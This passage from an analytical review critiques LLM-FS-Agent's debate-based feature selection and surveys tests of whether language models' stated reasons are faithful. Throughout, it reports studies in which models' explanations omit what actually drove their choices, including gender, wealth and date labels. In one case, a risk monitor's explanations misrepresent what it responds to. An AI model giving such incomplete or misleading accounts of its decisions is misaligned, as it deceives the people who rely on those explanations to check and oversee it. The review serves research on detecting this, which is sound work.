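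Suppose the lender runs the system on missed payments. The Initiator proposes 0.8. The Refiner also gets the feature's correlation with default and raises the score to 0.9. The Challenger objects that one late payment years ago means little, and proposes 0.5. The Judge then picks a weight for each side and combines the scores:

$$S_{\text{final}}=w_A\,S_{\text{refined}}+w_B\,S_{\text{challenged}},\qquad w_A+w_B=1$$

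If the two proposed scores are 0.9 and 0.5, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a final score of 0.78, while weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.66. The formula makes the arithmetic easy to check, but the weights, like the original scores, come from a language model. The final score must also lie between the two proposals, so if both are too high, no choice of weights can correct them.

The debate is short. The Refiner and the Challenger both respond to the Initiator, but neither receives the other's response, and no role answers objections. The Challenger doesn't get the statistics. The Judge's template omits the task and the feature's name, so the Judge has this information only if the Refiner or the Challenger mentions it. Such systems commonly use a single judge. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 38.4% use one.

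Each debate also covers only one feature. Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri expect the Challenger to point out redundancies, but its prompt doesn't list the other features. The Challenger could object that take-home pay usually overlaps with income, but the prompt wouldn't show whether the lender records income.

The templates for the Refiner, the Challenger and the Judge all put the score before the reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have helped to produce the score, as with GPT-4's replies in LLM-Select. The Judge's template also puts the final score before the weights that are supposed to determine it. Unless the model does the sum in hidden text first, it has to write the final score before choosing the weights.

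One advantage of the design over a single prompt is that the Judge's prompt includes the Refiner's and Challenger's arguments, so they come before the final score and could influence it. Swapping or deleting the arguments while keeping the two proposed scores would test whether they do, but Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri did not try this.

### Accuracy on the intrusion-detection data

Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri tested the system on CIC-DIAD 2024, a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices with 84 features. The classifier has to distinguish harmless traffic from two kinds of attack, brute-force attempts and the Mirai malware. They removed features that correlated above 0.9 with others. They also cut the harmless traffic from 183,595 records to 3,619, the same as the number of brute-force attempts, which left 12,408 records.

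Five small language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters then ranked the features, once with LLM-FS-Agent and once with LLM-Select. For each ranking, the researchers trained four classifiers (XGBoost, random forest, a support vector classifier and logistic regression) on the top 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 features. The only baseline without a language model was principal component analysis, which combines features into new ones and so doesn't select any. The study didn't test LASSO or any filter or wrapper method, although Memar and colleagues found that such methods generally beat selectors based on small language models.

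The table gives the changes from LLM-Select to LLM-FS-Agent, along with the time it took to train XGBoost on the selected features.

| Language model | Change in AUC | Change in accuracy | Training time, LLM-Select | Training time, LLM-FS-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −0.99% | −2.25% | 0.434 s | 0.108 s |
| Qwen | +0.46% | +1.21% | 0.117 s | 0.108 s |
| Gemma 3 | +0.50% | +1.49% | 0.101 s | 0.113 s |
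| Llama 3.2 | +0.15% | +0.45% | 0.252 s | 0.108 s |
| Phi-3 Mini | −0.64% | −1.97% | 0.121 s | 0.117 s |
| Average as published | +0.10% | +0.19% | 0.205 s | 0.111 s |
| Average recomputed | −0.10% | −0.21% | 0.205 s | 0.111 s |

The published average changes in AUC and accuracy have the wrong sign. The five changes in AUC average −0.10%, and the five in accuracy average −0.21%. XGBoost's average AUC is also lower with LLM-FS-Agent (0.9738) than with LLM-Select (0.9751), as is its average accuracy (0.8881 versus 0.8902). For the random forest, AUC falls by 0.0012 and accuracy rises by 0.0005. Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri found no significant effect on either measure in their own tests, so these differences are poor evidence that debate either helps or hurts.

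Even a clear gain over LLM-Select would have been hard to attribute to the debate, because LLM-FS-Agent's Refiner receives statistics about how each feature relates to the outcome, while LLM-Select uses names and descriptions. A fairer baseline would give a single model the same statistics and average four scores per feature, since LLM-FS-Agent makes four calls and LLM-Select's scoring method needs only one.

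The results across models are weak evidence for the "regularizing effect" that Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri describe, in which debate helps where LLM-Select did poorly and slightly hurts where it did well. The three models with the lowest scores under LLM-Select did improve, and the two with the highest got worse. But noise alone would tend to produce this pattern, because a model that did unusually well the first time will probably do less well the second. If debate evened out the differences between models, their results should also have moved closer together. Instead, the gap between the best and worst model grew from 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points in XGBoost accuracy, and it also grew in XGBoost AUC and in both measures with the random forest.

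### The 46% cut in training time

The study's only statistically significant result is that XGBoost trained 46% faster on the features from LLM-FS-Agent, an average reduction of 0.094 seconds (p = 0.028). Mistral and Llama account for 0.470 of the 0.471 seconds saved across all five models. For the other three, the average training time is 0.113 seconds with either method.

Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri attribute the speed-up to "more compact feature rankings". But both methods rank the features and then keep the same number, so XGBoost trains on the same number of columns either way. Some columns take longer to process than others, which might explain part of the difference. The computer may also have been busy during two of the LLM-Select runs.

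The p-value is also hard to reproduce. A paired t-test on the five pairs of training times in the table gives t ≈ 1.46 and p ≈ 0.22. The researchers may have run their test on individual training runs, but they don't say which observations they used. If they pooled many runs from the same five rankings, the test would treat those runs as more independent than they are.

They also argue that faster training makes up for the time the debate takes. The largest subset has 50 features, so the system debated at least 50 features and made at least 200 calls. That is 150 more than LLM-Select would need with one call per feature. If each call took one second, the lender would have to retrain the classifier about 1,600 times to make up the extra 150 seconds.

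### What the published rationales contain

Since accuracy hardly changed, the case for LLM-FS-Agent rests mostly on its written record. Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri print the Judge's final score and reasoning from four of the models for two features, the source port and the destination port. These numbers identify the program or service at each end of a connection.

| Feature | Qwen | Phi-3 Mini | Mistral | Gemma 3 |
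|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source port | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Destination port | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen's reason for giving the source port the maximum score is that "the analysis A has a higher weight than the analysis B". That reason doesn't mention ports, traffic or attacks, so an analyst reading it would learn that one argument outweighed another but not what either argument was.

The weights don't explain the score either. On a scale that ends at 1, a weighted average can equal 1.0 only if the proposed score was 1.0 in every analysis with a non-zero weight. So either both proposed scores were 1.0 and the weights made no difference, or analysis A had all the weight, or Qwen did not follow the formula. The published examples omit the weights and the two proposed scores, so readers can't tell which happened. Gemma's scores of 0.0 raise the same problem.

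In other cases, the reason seems to support a different score. Mistral gave the source port 0.1, although its text favours the Challenger for recognising "specific port associations with malicious traffic", which sounds like an argument for keeping the feature. Gemma gave the destination port 0.0, although its text describes the Challenger's broader perspective as more crucial for detecting threats and ends with a call for more comprehensive analysis. Language models that grade other models' answers can make similar mistakes. In *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026), human reviewers found cases where the evaluator's score was inconsistent with its written justification.

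Phi-3 Mini's text on the source port is more informative. It describes the port as having little correlation with malicious activity on its own, but adds that it could provide context when combined with other features. Several of the other texts dismiss a port because its correlation is weak. This reasoning is doubtful because port numbers are labels, not quantities. A particular port could be a strong sign of an attack even if higher port numbers are no more suspicious than lower ones.

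In their discussion, Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri credit the Judge with a "security-aware assessment" based on the understanding that attackers can easily spoof these fields. This point may well be right, but it comes from the researchers, since none of the eight rationales they published mentions spoofing.

We can't tell from the accuracy figures which model was right about the ports. Qwen and Gemma gave opposite scores to both ports, yet their feature rankings led to the two highest AUCs for XGBoost under LLM-FS-Agent, 0.9797 and 0.9782. Other features may carry much of the same information as the ports, and the larger subsets may have included the ports regardless of their scores.

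The study shows that small models can produce a readable record of how four prompts led to a score, but it doesn't measure any of the four properties that would make the record useful as an explanation. Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri did not test whether the reasons influenced the scores, compare the reasons with what the classifiers relied on, have security experts check them, or observe whether they helped anyone. Their qualitative evaluation of transparency consists of these printed examples and their own comments on them.

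### A reviewer whose score changes the selection

A reviewer can also contribute through its score alone. *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* trains a separate program by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and learns from rewards, to go through the features and select or skip each one. GPT-4o gives advice before each decision and reviews it afterwards. The reviewer's score $u$, between 0 and 1, enters the reward:

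$$R=\lambda\,R_{\text{data}}+(1-\lambda)(2u-1)$$

Here $R_{\text{data}}$ is the gain in validation performance minus penalties for the number of features and the overlap between them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this data reward relative to the review score. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7 and adding take-home pay earns a data reward of 0.1. A review score of 0.2 would make the total negative (0.07 − 0.18 = −0.11). Unlike LLM-FS-Agent's Challenger, this reviewer takes into account the features already selected, so it could mark take-home pay as redundant if income is among them.

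Removing the reviewer from the framework lowered average accuracy over the 12 classification datasets from 87.4% to 84.6%, about the same as with no language model at all (84.5%). Accuracy fell on ten of the datasets and stayed the same on two. The results include no measure of spread between runs, and some datasets are small, but they are better evidence for a reviewer than anything in the LLM-FS-Agent study. However, they are evidence only for the reviewer's scores, because the learning program never uses the short explanation that GPT-4o also writes each time.

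### What debate can add

A recorded debate is still useful because the Challenger has to write down at least one objection, whereas a single rationale usually gives only the case for its own score. If the lender later finds that old missed payments are a poor guide to default, it can check whether this objection was raised and how much weight it received. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), which stages a courtroom debate over decisions based on tabular data, defends its seven-turn procedure on similar grounds. It argues that in legal and other high-stakes settings, transparent procedure, adversarial testing of arguments and clear responsibility for each role are worth the higher cost.

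Better accuracy is a weaker reason to use debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested debate with 23 small models on arithmetic, word problems and multiple-choice questions. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, for nine replies in total. Debate raised average accuracy from 80.4% for a single reply to 84.4%, but a majority vote over nine independent replies reached 84.8% and used less than a third of the tokens. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of the gains from debate to voting. Neither study covers feature selection, where there may be no single correct score, but both suggest that LLM-FS-Agent should have to beat an average of independent scores.

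Ferreira and colleagues also found that giving models personas lowered accuracy, even when the personas were nearly identical. Their personas were deliberately eccentric, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the result may not apply to practical roles like Refiner and Challenger. Debate did correct some mistakes in their study. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of the same model.

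That comparison matters for LLM-FS-Agent because the same underlying model plays all four roles, which Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri acknowledge as a limitation. If the model wrongly rates ports as useless, the Challenger will probably make the same error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts and had language models review them. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so a more capable reviewer may explain the gain. Small outside reviewers did no better than the original model.

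More discussion could also make things worse. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models debating product attributes often agreed after one or two rounds and tended to accept each other's feedback, sometimes abandoning a correct answer. LLM-FS-Agent avoids some of this because neither the Refiner nor the Challenger receives the other's reply. But each is given the Initiator's score, which may pull its own score towards it.

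### Disagreement as a signal

The four models' scores for the source port range from 0.0 to 1.0. The lender could have a person examine a feature whose scores vary this widely, without assuming that any of the rationales is faithful.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models points to errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the answer was under a second model. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model helps most when the first is confident but wrong, because the first model's uncertainty then doesn't signal the error.

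Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, used disagreement to decide what people should check. Their dataset contained 4,917 words in context, each labelled with a meaning. Language models disputed 363 of the labels strongly enough for the researchers to send them to three lexicographers, who did not know which label was the original. The review led to 211 corrections and the removal of 56 unanswerable items, so nearly three quarters of the flagged items needed a change. The lexicographers didn't review the other 4,554 items, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

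Some disagreement is noise, however. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked six models to score how useful each survey question would be for predicting the answer to another. They repeated this up to 100 times per model and compared each model's rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. The averages were between 0.25 and 0.5, so the same model's rankings often differed between runs. LLM-FS-Agent's published examples contain only one score per model and feature, so some of the spread for the ports could disappear or reverse in a second run. The lender should score each feature several times with each model and flag it only if the scores differ more between models than between runs of the same model.

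Larger models may also disagree less. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the three features that different models named as most important to their decisions, and found average overlaps of 0.676 on one task and 0.729 on another. If two models agree on most features, a person can check the few on which they differ.

Agreement between models doesn't show that a feature is safe to keep, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. If every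 model has learned from the same credit tutorials, they could all recommend a feature for the same mistaken reason, and the lender would see no disagreement to investigate.

Human attention is also limited, so the lender needs a rule for when to ask an expert. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) offers one for choosing between new features that a language model proposes. A statistical model estimates how much each candidate would improve prediction and how uncertain that estimate is. The system consults an expert only if the possible gain from switching candidates justifies the effort. Suppose the estimated improvement in AUC is 0.010 to 0.030 for the leading candidate and 0.005 to 0.015 for the alternative. Switching could gain at most 0.005 (the alternative's best case of 0.015 minus the leader's worst case of 0.010), so asking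 is probably not worth an expert's time. If the alternative's range extended to 0.028, the possible gain would be 0.018 and asking would make more sense. The ranges come from the measured performance of earlier candidates, so the rule needs that data as well as the language model's output.

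## Testing stated reasons by changing the inputs

The lender can use disagreement between models to find scores that need a second look, but not to check whether a rationale gives the real reason for a score. The lender can test that by changing the prompt. If a language model writes that it scored missed payments at 0.9 because they correlate strongly with default, then putting a much weaker correlation in the prompt should lower the score. If the score stays at 0.9, the correlation probably wasn't the reason.

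A rationale also implies that the factors it omits did not matter. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example of an incomplete explanation in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations usually cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender.

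Turpin and colleagues ran some of the first tests of this kind in 2023, using prompts designed to bias the answer, such as ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They found that a model's explanation could cite weak evidence from the question and omit the stereotype that had influenced its choice.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automatically tests many candidate concepts in hiring, university admissions and loan approval, so researchers don't need to know in advance which bias to look for. It reports a concept if changing it significantly shifts the model's decisions but the model usually doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

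Unsound explanations also seem to be common. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed the concepts that models had cited in their answers to clinical questions. Only 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the cited anatomical concepts drove the answer. Some of the others may still have contributed, because when two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing one may not change the answer.

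### Necessity and sufficiency

Pawar and colleagues, in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured a factor's influence in two ways. Let $x$ be the original input and $y=M(x)$ the model's decision. To test whether feature $f$ is necessary, they changed only that feature, which gives the input $x_{-f}$, and counted how often the decision changed:

$$PN(f)=\frac{1}{n_f^-}\sum_{t=1}^{n_f^-}\mathbb{I}\bigl[M(x_{-f}^{(t)})\neq y\bigr]$$

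To test whether it is sufficient, they kept that feature and removed the other changeable information, which gives $x_{+f}$, and counted how often the decision stayed the same:

$$PS(f)=\frac{1}{n_f^+}\sum_{t=1}^{n_f^+}\mathbb{I}\bigl[M(x_{+f}^{(t)})=y\bigr]$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They ran each altered input three times, and $n_f^-$ and $n_f^+$ are the numbers of valid replies. With three valid replies, a score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

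The two scores can disagree. The toy classifier from the discussion of SHAP values predicts a risk of default only for borrowers with both a low income and a missed payment, so each trait is necessary for the prediction but neither is sufficient. Income and take-home pay could show the opposite pattern. A model might be able to judge what a borrower can afford from either one, so changing just one might not change the decision.

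Pawar and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model read a synthetic client profile with 18 features and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data. Each task had 100 inputs, and for each input the model also had to list the three features that had influenced it most, in order.

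For the advisor task, the necessity test replaced a value with a very different valid one, such as an income from the opposite end of the scale. The sufficiency test marked the other 17 client features as unknown. For the risk task, segments were deleted.

### A worked example

Suppose a model recommends an advisor and cites the client's financial goals, age and investible assets, in that order. The altered inputs produce these results:

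| Feature | Stated rank | Decision changed when the feature changed | Necessity | Decision kept with this feature alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial goals | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Age | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Investible assets | 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Net worth | not cited | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

Without ties, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ items is

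$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. By necessity, the three cited features rank first, third and second. The differences from the stated order are 0, 1 and 1, so $\rho=1-12/24=0.5$. By sufficiency they rank second, third and first, which gives $\rho=1-36/24=-0.5$. Net worth, which the model did not cite, has a higher necessity score than age, which it did.

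A correlation over three items is very coarse. Without ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a tie between two of the features adds 0.87, 0 and −0.87. An average of 0.35 could mean that about two thirds of the explanations have the order exactly right and the rest have it exactly backwards, or that nearly all have one adjacent pair swapped. If all three scores are equal, the correlation is undefined and the response is left out of the average. This excludes any response whose three cited features all have a necessity score of 1, although those are arguably three good citations.

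### What the top-three explanations got right

Pawar and colleagues tested eight model configurations, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning. The table shows the average correlation between the stated order and each score.

| Model | Advisor, necessity | Advisor, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
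| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

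Every average is positive, so the order carries some information, but no model does best throughout. Counting GPT-5.4 once instead of four times changes the averages by at most 0.05. The prompt told the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different and whether the feature alone would determine it, but their answers matched these criteria only partly. Four other prompts, including one that asked the models to simulate such changes, did not consistently improve the match with necessity.

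The models also left out influential features. In 57.6% of advisor responses, at least one uncited feature had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one. For sufficiency, the share was 58.1%. In the risk task, the shares were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. The model can omit at most one feature in that task, because a prompt contains at most four risk features and the model names three.

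The advisor figures make the models' choices look worse than they are. If a model picked three of the 18 features at random and no scores were tied, at least one uncited feature would outscore a cited one in 815 of the 816 possible picks. The comparison is also between the best of 15 uncited features and the worst of three cited ones, and with only three trials per feature, some of the 15 will score high by luck. On average, the three cited features had a necessity score of 0.584, and the three strongest uncited ones had 0.561. The models seem to choose reasonable features but often miss others that matter about as much.

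With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 less often omitted a feature with a higher sufficiency score. The share of advisor responses that did so fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. In the risk task, the share fell from 25% to 3%. The ordering of the cited features didn't improve as steadily.

Some omissions follow a pattern. When a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules), the models cited it in their explanations more often than any other risk feature, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings. Someone relying on the explanations would wrongly conclude that the monitor responds mostly to jailbreaks.

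Necessity scores also depend on how much the input changes. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky segment with another expression of the same risk, the average necessity of the first-cited feature was 0.311, compared with 0.706 when the replacement came from a contrasting category. They don't report how often a decision changed when they repeated the unaltered prompt, so some of the measured necessity may be noise.

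Ranking all the features would allow a finer comparison than using only three. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compares a model's stated ranking of features with a ranking based on how much performance drops when each one is missing. In one set of results for eight models, the correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.20 to 0.66, and only the highest was statistically significant. These models are older and mostly small.

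### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton and colleagues worked with free-text explanations, in which the model does not have to choose from a list. They used GPT-4o to identify the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and to write versions in which one concept had a different value or was missing. If $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are the versions of question $x$ that alter one concept $c$, the effect of that concept is the average change in the distribution of answers:

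$$\text{effect}(c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_k)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. A concept's mention rate is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mention rates across the concepts in a question.

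One question described a low-income man who asked for help with measurements and a rich man who double-checked an oven, and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answer, but never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. They also never mentioned the third concept, the event the men had signed up for, which had an effect of 0.03. The plain correlation between effect and mention rate across these three concepts is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report a score of −0.34, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Their score differs from the plain correlation because they pool information across questions to steady their estimates.

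In this case, GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be settled, and its explanations gave the ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, the model often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth evidently contributed to the model's refusal to choose, but its explanations left this out.

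Over 30 questions on social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the results don't establish which of these older models gave the best explanations. A single score can also conceal what is wrong with the explanations. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its explanations more often hid social bias, which may be worse than hiding a cautious refusal.

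### Removing what the explanation leaves out

Luo and colleagues try to repair incomplete explanations by changing the answer to fit the explanation. They first ask a model for an answer and an explanation. A second model then lists the concepts in the question, checks which ones the explanation includes as reasons for the answer, and deletes the rest from the question. The first model answers the shortened question in a new context, where it cannot see the original. In the nurse example, this would remove gender from the question before the model makes its final choice.

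If the second model makes no mistakes, the deleted concepts cannot influence the new answer. However, the new explanation must still credit every concept that remains, and it might not. The method also doesn't address unsound reasons, because any concept the explanation credits stays in the question whether or not it matters.

In their first experiment, Luo and colleagues added hints to factual questions, such as a remark that the user liked a particular option. For each model, they used about 100 questions on which the hint had changed the model's answer. They measured faithfulness much as Matton and colleagues did.

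| Data | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt against the problem | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Hints | Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| Social bias | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.803 |
| Social bias | Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.819 |

The gain is large on the hint questions, where there is one planted influence and an easy sentence to delete. On the social-bias questions it is smaller and the intervals overlap. Removal cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B but did not reduce it for Qwen3.5-9B. Different concepts appeared in the 9B model's stated reasons each time, so the method kept deleting different things. A second measure, the simulatability gain, improved clearly on the hint questions but only a little on the others.

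The lender could use the same idea when it scores features. If a rationale for missed payments cites only the correlation with default, the lender could delete the other statistics and ask for a new score. It has to choose carefully what to delete, though. If a rationale credits income but not take-home pay, deleting take-home pay removes little information, because income still provides much of it.

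### Judges that give a verdict and a reason

Like a selector, a language model that grades or compares texts returns a verdict and a reason for it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six such models compare pairs of texts. They gave each text an invented label, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels.

On answers to factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o preferred the first text by 30 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's preference shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its verdicts still shifted by 32 points. A judge whose reasons reveal a bias is easier to correct, but its decisions are still biased. These models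 are no longer current, and each result covers only 100 pairs.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examines how the reasons themselves change. Five small judge models were given summaries with labels saying whether a language model or an older program had written each one. The labels were false at first and then corrected. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of one summary, so the labels were the main difference between the texts. With an ordinary prompt, the judges reversed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after the correction.

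Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly reduced reversals (76% to 82%), perhaps because the printed template still puts the verdict before the explanation. A stricter procedure reduced them to between 5% and 22%. The judge must first write notes with quotations from the texts, and can give scores based on those notes only after they are locked. Part of the improvement may come from ties, which leave less to reverse. The judges called 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs equal under this procedure, compared with almost none under the ordinary prompt. The study gives no confidence intervals.

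Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a great deal when the verdict did not, with a distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, a distance that large would mean that two explanations of the same verdict were nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define. In that case, it would show little about how much each explanation changed.

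The locked notes are the most useful idea here for feature selection. LLM-FS-Agent's templates put the score before the reasoning. The lender could instead have the model first write down its evidence on missed payments, then use a second prompt to score the feature from those notes alone.

### A test for feature rankings

One can test a selector's rationale in the same way, by altering a value that the rationale cites and asking for the score again. The methods are published, but no published study appears to have used them to alter a statistic cited in a feature selector's rationale. In the nearest experiment, Memar and colleagues shuffled feature names, but they tracked which features the model chose, not what it wrote about them.

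LLM-FS-Agent is a good candidate because Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri give the Refiner statistics on how each feature correlates with the outcome. In the lender's records, the correlation between missed payments and default is 0.43. The test could go as follows:

1. Run the Refiner's prompt ten times without changes, and record the scores and how many of the rationales cite the correlation.
2. Change 0.43 to 0.05, leave everything else alone, and run the prompt ten more times.
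3. Restore the correlation, change something irrelevant of about the same length, such as the column's position in the file, and run it ten times again.

Suppose the average scores are 0.88, 0.55 and 0.87. The correlation clearly matters, so a rationale that cites it is sound on this point. If the second average were 0.87, the same rationale would be unsound. Runs on the unaltered input show how much the score varies when nothing is changed. If the standard deviation is 0.05 and each version is run ten times, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.02, so a fall of 0.33 is very unlikely to be chance.

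The same procedure can find omissions. The Refiner also receives the Initiator's score, which may never appear in its rationale. If changing that score from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the refined score, but the rationales still include only the correlation, they are incomplete. To test the final score, the lender would also have to rerun the Judge. If the Judge gives the Refiner a weight of 0.7 both times, a fall of 0.33 in the refined score lowers the final score by 0.23, but the Judge might also change the weights.

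The irrelevant change in step 3 is essential because an edit can evidently affect the choice by drawing attention to something, whatever the edit's content. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models pick one of several candidates and say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again. In one of three experimental designs, this moved the choice to the edited candidate significantly more often than an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). In the other two, the difference was not significant. The strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the profile the model had criticised than when it was added to one the model had not mentioned.

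Rastogi also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. The lender should therefore first check that a rationale quotes the correlation correctly. It should also read some replies by hand. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, one of Rastogi's early parsing rules recorded the model's choice as the option it had just rejected.

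A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The model may have learned in training that missed payments predict default, so it may disregard a correlation of 0.05 as implausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that this can still count against the explanation, which misstates the basis of the decision if it cites part of the input and the output stays the same without that part. They also warn that artificial inputs can themselves change how a model behaves. Lowering the correlation in smaller steps, such as from 0.43 to 0.35 and then to 0.25, would make the prompt less strange and show whether the score changes gradually with the correlation. The lender could also raise the weekday's correlation from 0 to 0.43.

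Phi-3 Mini's rationale on the source port, published in LLM-FS-Agent, would be easy to test. It cites a weak correlation, and if that held the score down to 0.65, a stronger correlation should raise it.

LLM-Select's scoring prompt contains no statistics, so the lender would have to change the feature's description instead. If a rationale says that recent missed payments signal current distress, the lender could change the description from a missed payment in the past year to one twenty years ago.

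Many rationales cite nothing in the prompt that an experimenter could change. For example, "A borrower who has missed payments before is more likely to struggle with a new loan" relies on general knowledge, which editing the prompt can't remove from the model. Replacing the feature's name would only confirm that the name matters. But the rationale does suggest how the model should treat other features. If the model gave missed payments a score of 0.9 because they show past trouble with debt, it should also give an earlier bankruptcy a high score.

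## Testing whether stated reasons predict what the model does

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) build a general test on the idea that a model's reason for one answer should carry over to related cases, for example from missed payments to bankruptcy. Reading a faithful explanation should therefore help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test doesn't require removing the cited reason from the prompt, so it can also cover reasons that come from general knowledge.

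Suppose a language model predicts that a borrower will default and gives missed payments as the reason. An observer sees the borrower's record and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer for a second borrower with the same income but no missed payments. The observer guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The simulatability gain is how much the explanation raises the observer's accuracy over many such pairs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and other language models as observers.

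An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

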